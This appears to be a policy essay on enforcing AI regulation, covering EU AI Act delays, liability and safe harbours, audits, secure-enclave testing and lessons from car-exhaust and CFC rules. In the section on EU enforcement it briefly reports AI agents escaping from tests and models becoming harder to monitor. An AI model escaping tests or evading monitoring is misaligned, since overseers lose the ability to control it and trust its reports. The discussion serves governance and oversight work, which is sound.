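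In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council blame the postponement on late standards and guidance, and on member states that were slow to set up enforcement authorities. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, considers the second delay more important because standards are voluntary and a company can show that it complies in other ways, while the Act can't work without national enforcement. Her argument is legally correct, but in practice a small company without a standard has to pay lawyers and engineers to work out what "robust" means, and may still get it wrong.

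The form of the original proposal also suggests that the standards mattered. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed linking the dates to the availability of standards or other support tools. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, duties on stand-alone systems would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that the tools were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest. Duties on systems in products would have applied after twelve months, and by August 2028 at the latest. If the Commission had wanted only to give industry more time, it could have proposed those final dates outright.

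Several business groups asked for more time during the Commission's consultation, while campaign groups and members of the public disputed the need for a new timeline. Telecoms companies wanted a full year after the standards were ready. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for fixed dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The final law uses those dates, but they were already the Commission's latest dates, so the match is weak evidence of CCIA's influence. CCIA did get fixed dates, which the member states' governments and two parliamentary committees also preferred.

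Other parts of the package are harder to explain by missing standards. The Commission estimated that the later dates would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. The largest single saving, almost €223 million a year, came from weakening a duty to train staff to use AI, a change unrelated to the late standards. Governments had also been demanding simpler rules to make European companies more competitive. The Commission did no separate impact assessment, so it published no full comparison with alternatives such as keeping the date and enforcing gently at first.

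Missing standards and authorities gave legislators a real problem, and pressure from industry and governments probably made postponement the preferred solution. The documents don't show exactly how much each contributed. Timely standards would probably have made delays of 12 to 16 months much harder to justify.

The effects will last longer than the delay. A provider that puts a system on the market before the new date can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the new requirements, until it changes the design significantly. The postponement also temporarily weakens liability. The EU's new product liability rules take effect in December 2026, but for almost a year after that, a stand-alone system's failure to meet the high-risk requirements won't lead courts to presume it was defective.

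The final version also changed the value of finishing standards early. Under the Commission's proposal, standards confirmed in December 2026 would have brought the duties on stand-alone systems into force in June 2027. Under the final law, the duties start in December 2027 even if the standards are ready sooner. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that they also start if the standards still aren't ready. Under the proposal, companies that helped write the standards could have postponed their own duties by working slowly. The fixed date removes that incentive, but it also means engineers can't bring the protection forward by finishing early. If the standards are late again, companies will have the same argument for another postponement.

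### What a standard is worth in court

Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards already have legal force in the United States, because courts judge negligence by reasonable practice. Their main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. As with industry customs, ignoring a standard hurts a defendant's case more than following it helps.

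A concrete standard is more useful to a claimant than a vague one. If a standard tells developers to identify and manage risks, almost any company can produce documents to show that it did. If it allows one dangerous answer in 10,000 attempts and the defendant's model gave one in 50, the claimant can show the jury how far the model fell short. This also helps with causation, since a model that met the standard would probably have refused the person who misused it.

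Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Failing to meet such a standard doesn't create liability by itself. Mondaq describes the exact meaning as unclear but suggests that courts may count an audit in the company's favour. The benefit may be modest, because the law covers audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, which for a leading AI developer largely means SB 53. A favourable audit would show a jury that the developer had kept its own promises, but not whether those promises were adequate.

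The phrase "not conclusive" does help with another problem, which is that companies will optimise for the test. If they know the questions, they can train a model to refuse those and little else. Keeping the questions secret and changing them regularly makes this harder, but a company can still concentrate on whatever auditors usually check. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance procedures existed alongside "strategic overlooking" of inconvenient safety problems. They want standards to require evidence that a company is looking for new dangers, including a record of the risks it decided to accept and why.

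A broad duty alongside the test gives companies a reason to care about dangers the test misses. If a developer passes every audit but knows about a flaw that no auditor looked for, a jury can still find it negligent. Companies therefore have less certainty, and they will complain that they can be sued even after spending money to meet a standard. This is the main argument for a safe harbour, which protects a company from some liability if it meets a stated standard.

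### What a safe harbour would buy

Ball's proposal is the best-known version for AI. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. Certification would be voluntary and would protect a developer from tort claims when its customers misused its models, though not from claims under laws on matters such as civil rights. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly to keep up with AI.

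SB 813 started out close to this idea. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a policy organisation where Ball was a fellow, as the source of the January 2026 version. An earlier version would have let private bodies certify AI systems and given certified developers a legal presumption in their favour in civil suits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Legislators later removed the presumption. In July, the bill would still have created a commission on AI safety standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), but the signed law leaves the work to an existing agency.

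Whether a full safe harbour would have made technical work more valuable depends on the standard. The developer in the earlier example has $5 billion in assets and a system that could do $200 billion of harm. Under strict liability it chose basic precautions, at a total expected cost to itself of $60 million. The table shows what it would do if certification removed all of its liability. The paperwork row assumes a certifier that asks only for documents, which cost $1 million to prepare.

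| What the certifier requires | Cost of meeting it | Does the developer join? | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbour on offer | – | – | 1% |
| Paperwork only | $1 million | Yes | 2% |
| Basic precautions | $10 million | Yes | 1% |
| Advanced precautions | $50 million | Yes | 0.5% |
| Comprehensive precautions | $200 million | No | 1% |

A safe harbour for advanced precautions halves the risk, because the developer would rather spend $50 million and be protected than face an expected cost of $60 million. Victims lose their claim to the developer's $5 billion, but their expected uncompensated loss falls from $1.95 billion to $1 billion.

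Granting a safe harbour for paperwork increases the risk. If certifying bodies compete for customers, the developer will choose the cheapest, so one lax certifier could ruin the scheme. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this race to the bottom and relies on government to oversee the certifiers. But officials would need to know which precautions work to recognise a lax certifier, so the government would still need technical expertise under private certification.

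The safe harbour gives developers a reason to fund safety research. The developer in the example wouldn't pay for advanced precautions under strict liability alone, but would pay $50 million for them if the safe harbour protected it. It would also pay for research that makes those precautions cheaper, since it keeps the savings.

The safe harbour would give the developer no financial reward for research that goes beyond the standard. Suppose an invention would halve the remaining risk, from 0.5% to 0.25%. That would be worth $500 million to society. To the developer, it would be worth $12.5 million under strict liability and nothing under the safe harbour. The lost reward is only a fortieth of the benefit to society, because the developer could never have paid the full cost of the catastrophe.

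A safe harbour removes more of the reward for reducing harm when the developer can pay for that harm. In the $50 million example, halving the last $0.2 million of expected harm was worth $0.1 million a year to a strictly liable developer, which was the whole benefit to society. A safe harbour would remove that entire reward. The case for a safe harbour is therefore better for catastrophes than for ordinary accidents. Under negligence, the usual rule in the United States, a careful developer shouldn't have to pay for the remaining harm anyway, so a safe harbour removes less reward and mostly protects the developer from mistaken verdicts and legal bills.

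Certifiers could restore some of the reward for inventing safeguards by raising the standard whenever a better one became affordable. The company that invented it could then charge others for it, or at least comply before they did. But a company that invented an expensive safeguard would raise its own future costs, so outsiders would still do most of that research.

A cap on liability would preserve more of a developer's incentive to prevent accidents than full protection from liability would. Kierans and colleagues suggest a certification scheme modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, which would cap liability for developers that adopt rigorous safety practices. If certification for advanced precautions limited damages to $1 billion, the developer would expect to pay $5 million in damages on top of the $50 million. The total of $55 million is less than $60 million, so it would join. It would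 still pay in full for any accident below $1 billion, so it would still have reason to prevent those accidents. Weil objects that a cap leaves the public with the risk of the worst outcomes. That is true, but the public already bears much of this risk without a cap, because a developer with $5 billion could not pay for most of a $200 billion loss.

This developer would not take the comprehensive precautions at their current price under any voluntary scheme, because it will spend at most $60 million to escape liability, which is what liability costs it. Ball's version, which covers only misuse by customers, would be worth less. Engineers could solve this by bringing the cost of the precautions below $60 million. Until they do, the government has to make the precautions compulsory to reduce the risk to 0.1%.

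## Whether rules can be enforced without technical measures

A compulsory precaution reduces risk only if developers expect someone to notice when they leave it out. An inspector can see whether a factory machine has a guard, but finding out whether an AI safeguard works requires tests, access to the model and a way to check the developer's reports. The more of this inspectors can already do, the less enforcement depends on inventing new technical measures.

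### Measurement and the cost of oversight

Jacob Steinhardt runs Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for studying how AI systems behave. He argues that voters and policymakers already want to regulate AI but lack the measurements, cheap tests and well-specified policies to do it well. He sees the same pattern in climate policy, food safety and pandemic response.

Measuring the growth of AI training runs helps governments plan. The research group Epoch AI reports that the computing power used to train leading models has grown by a factor of four to five each year. At that rate, a developer whose largest training run is a tenth of a legal threshold will cross it in about a year and a half, so an agency can estimate how many companies it will soon have to supervise.

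Public measurements can also put pressure on developers. Companies compete for high places on Chatbot Arena, a ranking of models, and advertise their positions. Steinhardt knows of no good public measures of how often models flatter users, deceive them or reinforce their delusions. These behaviours are much of what the families suing OpenAI complain about. Companies could optimise for a ranking based on such measures too, but it would still help customers and juries compare models.

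Regulators need measurements that outsiders can repeat. The EU's AI Act requires standardised, up-to-date evaluations of the most capable models, but developers largely decide how to test their own models. If one company reports dangerous answers in 2% of trials and another reports 5%, the second company may have asked harder questions. Running the same test on both models would show which is safer, at least on those questions.

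Good tests are expensive. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, often spends months of staff time on a single set of tests. It pays people to do the same tasks for comparison, runs many trials, and analyses the records by hand to learn why a model succeeded or failed. Groups of agents produce even more to read. In its August 2026 report on the Hugging Face attack, METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged by about 1,200 agents. Reading one a minute would take over seven months of full-time work. Steinhardt has an interest in the argument because Transluce makes software that speeds up such analysis, but nobody could supervise many groups of agents like this by reading everything.

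### Assessment, access, verification and security

Building such tools for regulators is part of what *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) calls technical AI governance. The term excludes research that directly makes systems safer. Most of the problems the paper lists concern four abilities that regulators and auditors need.

Assessment means finding out what a system can do and what effects it has. Testers can't try every prompt. GPT-2, an early language model, had about $10^{94}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens, more than the number of particles in the observable universe. If a model shows no dangerous ability when tested, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have used the wrong prompts.

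Access means being able to examine a system and the records about it. An auditor who can only send prompts to a model may get misleading results and learn little about why it fails. Access to the model's internal workings would help, but would also make the model easier to steal.

Verification means checking a specific claim, such as a developer's claim that it removed documents about dangerous viruses from its training data. Searching the cleaned data isn't enough, because the developer may have trained the model on different data. Researchers have proposed a way to prove which data produced a model, but it can miss small harmful additions, and the developer has to show the checker its data, weights and code.

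Security means keeping people from using or altering a system without permission. A law can require a developer to run a filter alongside its model, but a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filter.

### One rule from detection to penalty

Suppose a law covers every model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations and requires each one to pass the biological weapons test from the earlier example before release, with no successes in 30,000 attempts. An agency would need six steps to enforce this law.

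| Step | What legal power, staff or will can achieve | What needs new technology |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that the law covers a developer | Inspect accounts, chip purchases and cloud bills | Recognising a large training run that nobody declared |
| Obtain access | Demand it, with fines for refusal | Nothing essential, though secure hardware would reduce the risk of theft |
| Run the test | Hire testers and pay for computing | Nothing essential, though automation would cut the cost |
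| Interpret the result | Act on a failed test | Showing that a model which passes is safe |
| Prove a breach | Use records and witnesses | Showing, without trusting the developer, that the model in use is the one that passed |
| Impose a penalty | Fine the developer or block the model | Nothing |

A large developer that sells its models is easy to find. A training run on 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, reaches the threshold in about 29 days, and a project of that size produces invoices. A developer trying to hide could divide the work among five cloud companies, each of which would see a job only a fifth as large. To catch this, the cloud companies would have to recognise training from patterns of chip use, without reading their customers' data, and then share what they find. Reuel and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

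Regulators' access to AI models depends mainly on the law. The EU had to wait months to test Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, after US export control orders, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* A better test would not have given the EU access any sooner.

Running the test mostly takes labour. At ten minutes each, 30,000 attempts would take 5,000 hours, or about a month's work for all 36 people in the EU's evaluation unit (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Software can make most of the attempts, but experts still have to guide it.

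A single dangerous answer is enough to show that a model is unsafe. A passed test is much harder to interpret, because it covers only the kinds of attack the testers tried, and someone may later invent a new one. A regulator therefore needs less science to identify unsafe models than to certify that a model is safe.

To prove a breach, the agency has to link the test result to the model that people are using. Suppose a model passes a test in March and the developer retrains it in April without testing it again. The agency would normally learn this from the developer's records, and could also learn it from an employee. If the developer falsifies the records and no employee reports it, the agency needs a technical way to tell the two versions apart.

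### Testing a model without copying it

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. It could let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights, in roughly these steps:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on a program that puts the auditor's questions to the model and releases only the scores.
2. The enclave loads the program and produces a signed statement identifying it. Both sides check that it is the program they agreed on.
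3. The developer sends the weights and the auditor sends the questions, each encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases the scores with another signature.

The auditor never holds the weights, and the developer can't train the model to pass the test because it never sees the questions. Limiting the enclave's output also limits how much of the weights someone could steal through it. If the enclave releases only 30,000 yes-or-no results, it reveals less than four kilobytes of information, while a large model's weights can take up a trillion bytes. The developer still has to trust that the hardware doesn't leak in some other way.

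The enclave can also issue a certificate for the exact model it tested. If the developer later serves customers from enclaves too, each answer can come with a certificate for the model that produced it, and a mismatch between the two certificates would show that someone had changed the model since the audit.

Reuel and colleagues describe several obstacles to the method. Existing chips lack the low-level software it needs, and the extra computing would limit it to a few critical systems. Developers may also update their models more often than auditors can test them. It is also unclear how well the method would stop a dishonest auditor from extracting the weights.

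Meanwhile, a developer can let auditors work on its premises and its own computers under a confidentiality agreement. This needs no new hardware, but it requires more trust on both sides than an enclave does, and the developer may see the questions. Enclaves would be more useful where the two sides distrust each other, as when a foreign government wants to test an American model. In either arrangement, the quality of the questions limits the quality of the result.

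### What an auditor can measure today

METR's best-known measurement, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Steinhardt considers it a good example of a measurement that helps governments plan. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

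An auditor could therefore enforce a rule with a time-horizon threshold of eight hours, but not one with a threshold of 40, because the tests can't reliably distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 100-hour one. Measurements within the tests' reliable range can also change. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for some recent models by up to 20%. A model measured at 11 hours could have dropped to 8.8, so a rule with a ten-hour threshold would have covered it only before the correction.

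Raising the ceiling takes time and money because people also have to do the longer tasks. Suppose auditors want 100 tasks of 64 hours each, and three people attempt each task for $100 an hour. The human comparison alone would cost about $1.9 million. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that a stricter version of the horizon, based on tasks that models complete 80% of the time, was doubling roughly every four months. If the 50% horizon grows equally fast, raising the ceiling from 16 to 64 hours would gain only about eight months. The next set of tasks, at 256 hours each, would cost four times as much.

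A legislature can partly work around the ceiling by deciding who bears the uncertainty. It could apply its strictest duties to any model that reaches 16 hours, or require the developer to prove that its model is below a higher limit. Either rule would give developers a reason to pay for better tests, but it would also hold back some harmless models until those tests existed.

Other measurements are more dependable. An auditor with access to a company's records can check whether it followed its safety framework and whether a filter was running on a given day. Testers can measure how often known attacks succeed and show that a model has at least a certain level of ability. They are much less able to establish the upper limit of a model's abilities or predict how a large group of agents will behave together.

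### The EU's first months of enforcement

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office can first demand documents, then evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to source code if necessary. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. The developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

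The AI Office began by requesting information from companies. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, dates the first requests to 24 August. They went to more than 30 companies, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Some requests concerned security, outside testing and monitoring after release, while others concerned copyright and summaries of training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The office needed no new technology to send these requests within about three weeks.

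On 6 November, the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that companies had been reporting incidents but that the reports didn't give Brussels an overall picture. She told journalists that officials had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

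Those gaps need different remedies. If a company knows about an incident and doesn't report it, the threat of a fine may be enough to make it report. If its monitoring missed the incident, the company can't report such incidents until the monitoring improves. A fine could push the company to invest in monitoring, but someone still has to make the monitoring work. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

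Other obstacles to enforcement have little to do with technology. Four members of the European Parliament say the rules don't cover research, testing or development, which is when the known escapes happened. The Commission replies that it can act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Only a court can settle this disagreement, unless legislators amend the law.

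The AI Office also has only about 125 staff, and Christoph cites a recommendation that it should have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030. He thinks even fewer outsiders are qualified to evaluate the most advanced models, so money alone won't fill the posts quickly. The office can consult a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission has also invited bids for technical help, including evaluating AI agents.

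In an open letter that Uuk describes, several campaign groups and researchers asked European leaders to have the Commission use its full range of powers, including fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

### Audits in Illinois, California and Washington

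Illinois addresses the problem of self-reporting with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law makes Illinois the first American state to require independent audits of leading AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Companies that train the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue must be audited every year. The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a year after the disclosure and whistleblower duties.

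Under the Illinois bill, an auditor checks whether a developer has complied with its own safety framework, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*. How much technology this takes depends on what the developer promised. The auditor can read meeting minutes to check that two executives approved each release, but would need a test that nobody has perfected to check that no model will give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. A developer that wants a clean audit therefore has a reason to promise procedures rather than safety outcomes.

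Illinois relies on its attorney general to enforce the law, which gives injured people no new right to sue. The government technology supplier Carahsoft lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $1 million penalty is 0.005% of revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% in the EU. Better auditing tools would make violations easier to prove but not much more expensive for the developer.

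California's AB 1405, as CalMatters described it in June 2026, would require a state agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, a year after the Illinois audits begin. The register would help developers find auditors and could make auditors easier to hold to account, but it wouldn't provide a reliable way to test models.

The White House Accord also calls for an external auditor, along with internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Even if an auditor has a good test and finds a serious failure, the accord gives nobody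 the power to fine the company or stop a release. A state might still sue a company that misled customers about keeping its promise.

### What rules can do with existing tools

Critics of Steinhardt's view can point to a good deal of enforcement that needs little new technology. Illinois requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger. The EU has opened channels for whistleblowers, for complaints about AI systems, and for companies that build on other developers' models. An employee who has seen a failed test can tell a regulator what an outside evaluation might miss. The design of these channels still matters. Two of the EU's three require complainants to give their names, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

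Prompt action by regulators can also change companies' behaviour before anyone pays a fine. Christoph cites the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. The European Commission opened a case against X within months of the rules taking effect. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but he says platforms that might have treated compliance as a formality took it more seriously.

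A lack of measurement tools can also become a reason to delay rules, just as late standards did when the EU postponed its high-risk duties. Reuel and colleagues warn against relying only on technical fixes for social problems. Many of the tools they discuss are speculative, and they don't claim that all are feasible. If legislators had waited for such tools, the AI Office couldn't have asked OpenAI about its incidents in November.

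A simple calculation shows how better tests and stronger enforcement affect each other. Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion can save €100 million by leaving out a required safeguard, and the maximum EU fine is €600 million. The agency obtains access to 80% of offenders' models, its tests detect the breach in a quarter of those, and it fines half of the offenders it detects. The table gives the developer's expected fine, assuming every fine is the maximum.

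| | Agency fines half of those it detects | Agency fines all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Tests detect 25% of breaches | €60 million | €120 million |
| Tests detect 50% of breaches | €120 million | €240 million |

In the top left case, the developer profits from breaking the rule. The agency could deter it without new technology by being more determined, and better tests alone would also be enough. But the two changes also make each other more valuable. Better tests add €60 million to the expected fine if the agency is timid, €120 million if it is determined, and nothing if it never fines anyone.

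The Illinois law caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, so even if auditors detected every breach, any further deterrence would have to come from reputational damage and lawsuits. Better tests are therefore more useful to the EU, which can impose larger fines, than to Illinois, provided the EU is willing to impose them.

Steinhardt's claim that governments mainly lack tools fits some of this evidence. The EU can't easily verify what companies declare, and companies themselves miss some incidents. But staff shortages, disputed legal authority and American export controls also hindered the first months of EU enforcement, and Trump firmly opposes regulating the industry. Political support for regulation may grow, since Uuk reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. If Congress passes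 stronger rules, the lack of good tests will matter more than it did while nobody could impose a penalty.

### Checking a deliberate slowdown

Existing tools are weakest for rules about how fast developers may advance. In July 2026, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools that would make deliberate pacing possible. A company or country that agrees to slow down wants to know that its rivals have too, but a secret training run may produce no victims and no product until it has already given someone an advantage. Koonin (2026), a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, considers it broadly feasible to regulate how people use AI within a country. He argues that enforcement at the global frontier of development is fundamentally different from earlier controls on technologies with both civilian and military uses, because compliance is difficult to verify.

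One method that might help is to have trusted computers check a chip's location by timing its replies. Light travels about 3,000 kilometres in ten milliseconds, so if a signal gets to the chip and back within that time, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. This would make it harder to move chips secretly to an unmonitored data centre.

Inspectors could check a declared training run if the developer saved fingerprints of the model's weights at regular intervals. They would choose some intervals at random, repeat the training on a neutral set of computers and compare the results. If the developer had lied about 50 of 1,000 intervals, repeating 30 would give inspectors about a 79% chance of catching at least one lie, using roughly 3% of the original computing. But training includes some randomness, so an honest repetition may not match exactly. The developer and inspectors would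 also have to find computers they both trust.

This wouldn't reveal a run that the developer never declared. Inspectors could visit data centres and count chips without new technology, but they would also need to know what the chips were doing. The common rule in Gan's model nearly stops capability research. To enforce a rule that strict, inspectors would have to tell research apart from serving customers on nearly every chip, without exposing customers' data or companies' secrets. Reuel and colleagues warn that governments could also use such monitoring to spy on people who use powerful chips legitimately. They suggest designing it so that chip owners supply evidence voluntarily and regulators gain no remote control. That would protect privacy better, but the scheme would work only if owners who supplied nothing faced an inspection or a penalty.

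## Whether the remedy or the rule came first in other industries

To support his view, Steinhardt argues that technology has driven regulation in other industries by making a harm measurable or good behaviour cheap. If cheap remedies usually came before rules, AI engineers should reduce the cost of safeguards before legislators demand them. But legislators who wait for a cheap remedy may wait a long time if rules usually produced those remedies.

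Legislators who don't want to wait for a remedy can pass technology-forcing regulation, which requires performance that no company can yet deliver. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, explain that such a law can set a result and let companies choose the method, or it can name an undeveloped technology that experts expect to work. Both approaches rely on engineers succeeding in time.

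### Car exhaust

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburnt fuel) by 90% by 1975, and nitrogen oxides by 90% by 1976. The limits were 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide, 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. The historian Ann Johnson writes in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (2016) that no existing technology could meet these limits.

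By the late 1950s Eugene Houdry had invented a rudimentary catalytic converter, a device that turns exhaust pollutants into less harmful gases, but carmakers didn't install it. Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* reports that the US government accused them of conspiring for years to keep emission controls off the market, and that the antitrust case ended in a settlement.

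The car industry fought the 1970 Clean Air Act. Lee Iacocca, then an executive at Ford, warned that it "could prevent continued production of automobiles", according to *Clean Air Act of 1970*, a page from the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy site that collects failed predictions of this kind. But Phil Myers, the president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, supported the Act. He thought that individual buyers wouldn't pay more for a cleaner car, so the government had to create the market, according to Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*.

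The emissions rule led General Motors to introduce the catalytic converter in 1974. The converter eventually cut carbon monoxide by up to 96% and nitrogen oxides by up to 76%, according to EBSCO's *Automakers Introduce the Catalytic Converter*. Lead in petrol ruins a converter, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) needed a second rule requiring unleaded petrol in cars that had one.

Even so, carmakers missed the deadlines. Congress moved the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the other two to 1981. It also relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile, reducing the required cut from 90% to about 75%. Standards tightened again from the 1990s. In *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation*, Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2011) examined patents from the whole period and concluded that the standards led both carmakers and their suppliers to innovate.

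A demanding rule doesn't always work this well, even in the same industry. In 1970 another federal agency, which became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, ordered carmakers to install automatic crash protection, meaning airbags, for front seats by July 1973. Carmakers opposed this too, and the agency repeatedly changed course and missed its goals. According to Lee and colleagues, the economists David Gerard and Lester Lave had attributed the difference to how easily each agency could postpone its targets. The EPA needed an act of Congress, while the safety agency could act on its own, so carmakers had more to gain from resisting it. Lee and colleagues think this explanation leaves out how hard the technology was, since airbags required carmakers and suppliers to develop a complicated system together.

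A rule that succeeds in forcing a new technology isn't necessarily worth its cost. In *Environmental Policy Since Earth Day I*, a review of the environmental laws of the 1970s, Freeman judged that the benefits of removing lead from petrol exceeded the costs, but that those of controlling vehicle pollution did not.

### Replacing CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut by 1998 and restricted trade with countries that did not join.

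The number of American patents mentioning any of 14 candidate substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals was flat before the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987 and then rose steeply. Dugoua (2021) counted these patents in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* to test the common account that the treaty succeeded because substitutes were ready. She compared them with patents on other industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection with ozone, and estimated that the treaty increased patenting on the substitutes by 400%. Another method, which weights the comparison chemicals to resemble the substitutes more closely, gave an increase of about 135%.

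Patenting of the substitutes rose gradually after governments signed the treaty, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. If companies had already invented the substitutes and kept them secret, they should have rushed to file patents as soon as governments signed. Dugoua also found a similar rise for substitutes not used in consumer appliances, so pressure from shoppers is unlikely to explain the increase.

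Chemists had long known of the substitute molecules and had patented some in the 1930s, but nobody had settled how toxic they were, how to make them cheaply in bulk or how to adapt existing equipment to use them. Manufacturers had begun researching these questions in the late 1970s but stopped around 1981, when they expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of further regulation.

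DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, shows how a company's interests can change. In 1980 it helped organise a trade association to resist new limits. British scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and by September 1986 DuPont supported an international limit. In March 1988, within a week of a report of ozone loss over the northern hemisphere, it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

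DuPont's officials said they supported restrictions on CFCs because of the science. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) gives a more commercial explanation. CFCs had become a low-profit business, and DuPont feared strict American rules that wouldn't bind its foreign competitors. The substitutes promised higher margins and fewer rivals, but they were projected to cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, and nobody would buy them unless governments restricted CFCs. DuPont, the company best placed to sell the substitutes, therefore came to want restrictions. An AI developer with a good safeguard that its competitors lack could have a similar motive.

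The high price of CFC substitutes mattered less than it sounds because a refrigerator contains little refrigerant. The National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) put the price of CFCs at $2,250 a tonne. If a refrigerator held a quarter of a kilogram, its CFC cost about 56 cents, and a substitute at ten times the price would have added about $5. Similarly, an AI safeguard can raise computing costs by a large percentage but raise a product's price by a smaller one if most of that price covers other things.

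Forecasts of the total cost varied widely. The National Academies estimated $2 billion a year for the whole United States, or $20 billion over a decade. *The High Cost Of Cool*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes much regulation, predicted $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over a decade for refrigeration and air conditioning alone. Hammitt (2000), in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, checked earlier forecasts against later market prices. Forecasts from 1986 greatly overestimated the cost of limiting the two most common CFCs, but those from August 1988, after the treaty, appear to have been too low.

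The 1987 treaty set modest limits, which governments tightened in 1990 and 1992 until they became a complete ban. Dugoua argues that each step made the next one easier, because binding limits led companies to do research that reduced the expected cost of stricter limits.

### Methane from space

Steinhardt writes that oil and gas companies leaked huge amounts of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, until infrared imaging made the leaks visible from space. He adds that companies now repair major leaks within days of detection, and that satellite measurement led the EU to require "satellite-verified standards" for imported fossil fuels.

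The EU adopted its methane regulation in 2024, and the monitoring requirements for imports apply from 1 January 2027. The system described in the European Commission's *Commission provides clarity on how to effectively implement EU rules* (July 2026) relies largely on paperwork. Importers with complicated supply chains can use certificates to show compliance, without physically tracing particular cargoes. The announcement doesn't mention satellites. Satellites may have helped persuade legislators to act, and they can still expose large leaks, but the term "satellite-verified" overstates their role in how importers comply.

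A satellite can show that a particular site is leaking, but an importer also needs to know whether its gas came from that site. Orrick's *Uncertain Times for the EU Methane Regulation* (2026), a law firm's briefing, warns that buyers of gas from markets such as the United States may be unable to identify the producer because gas is traded so freely there.

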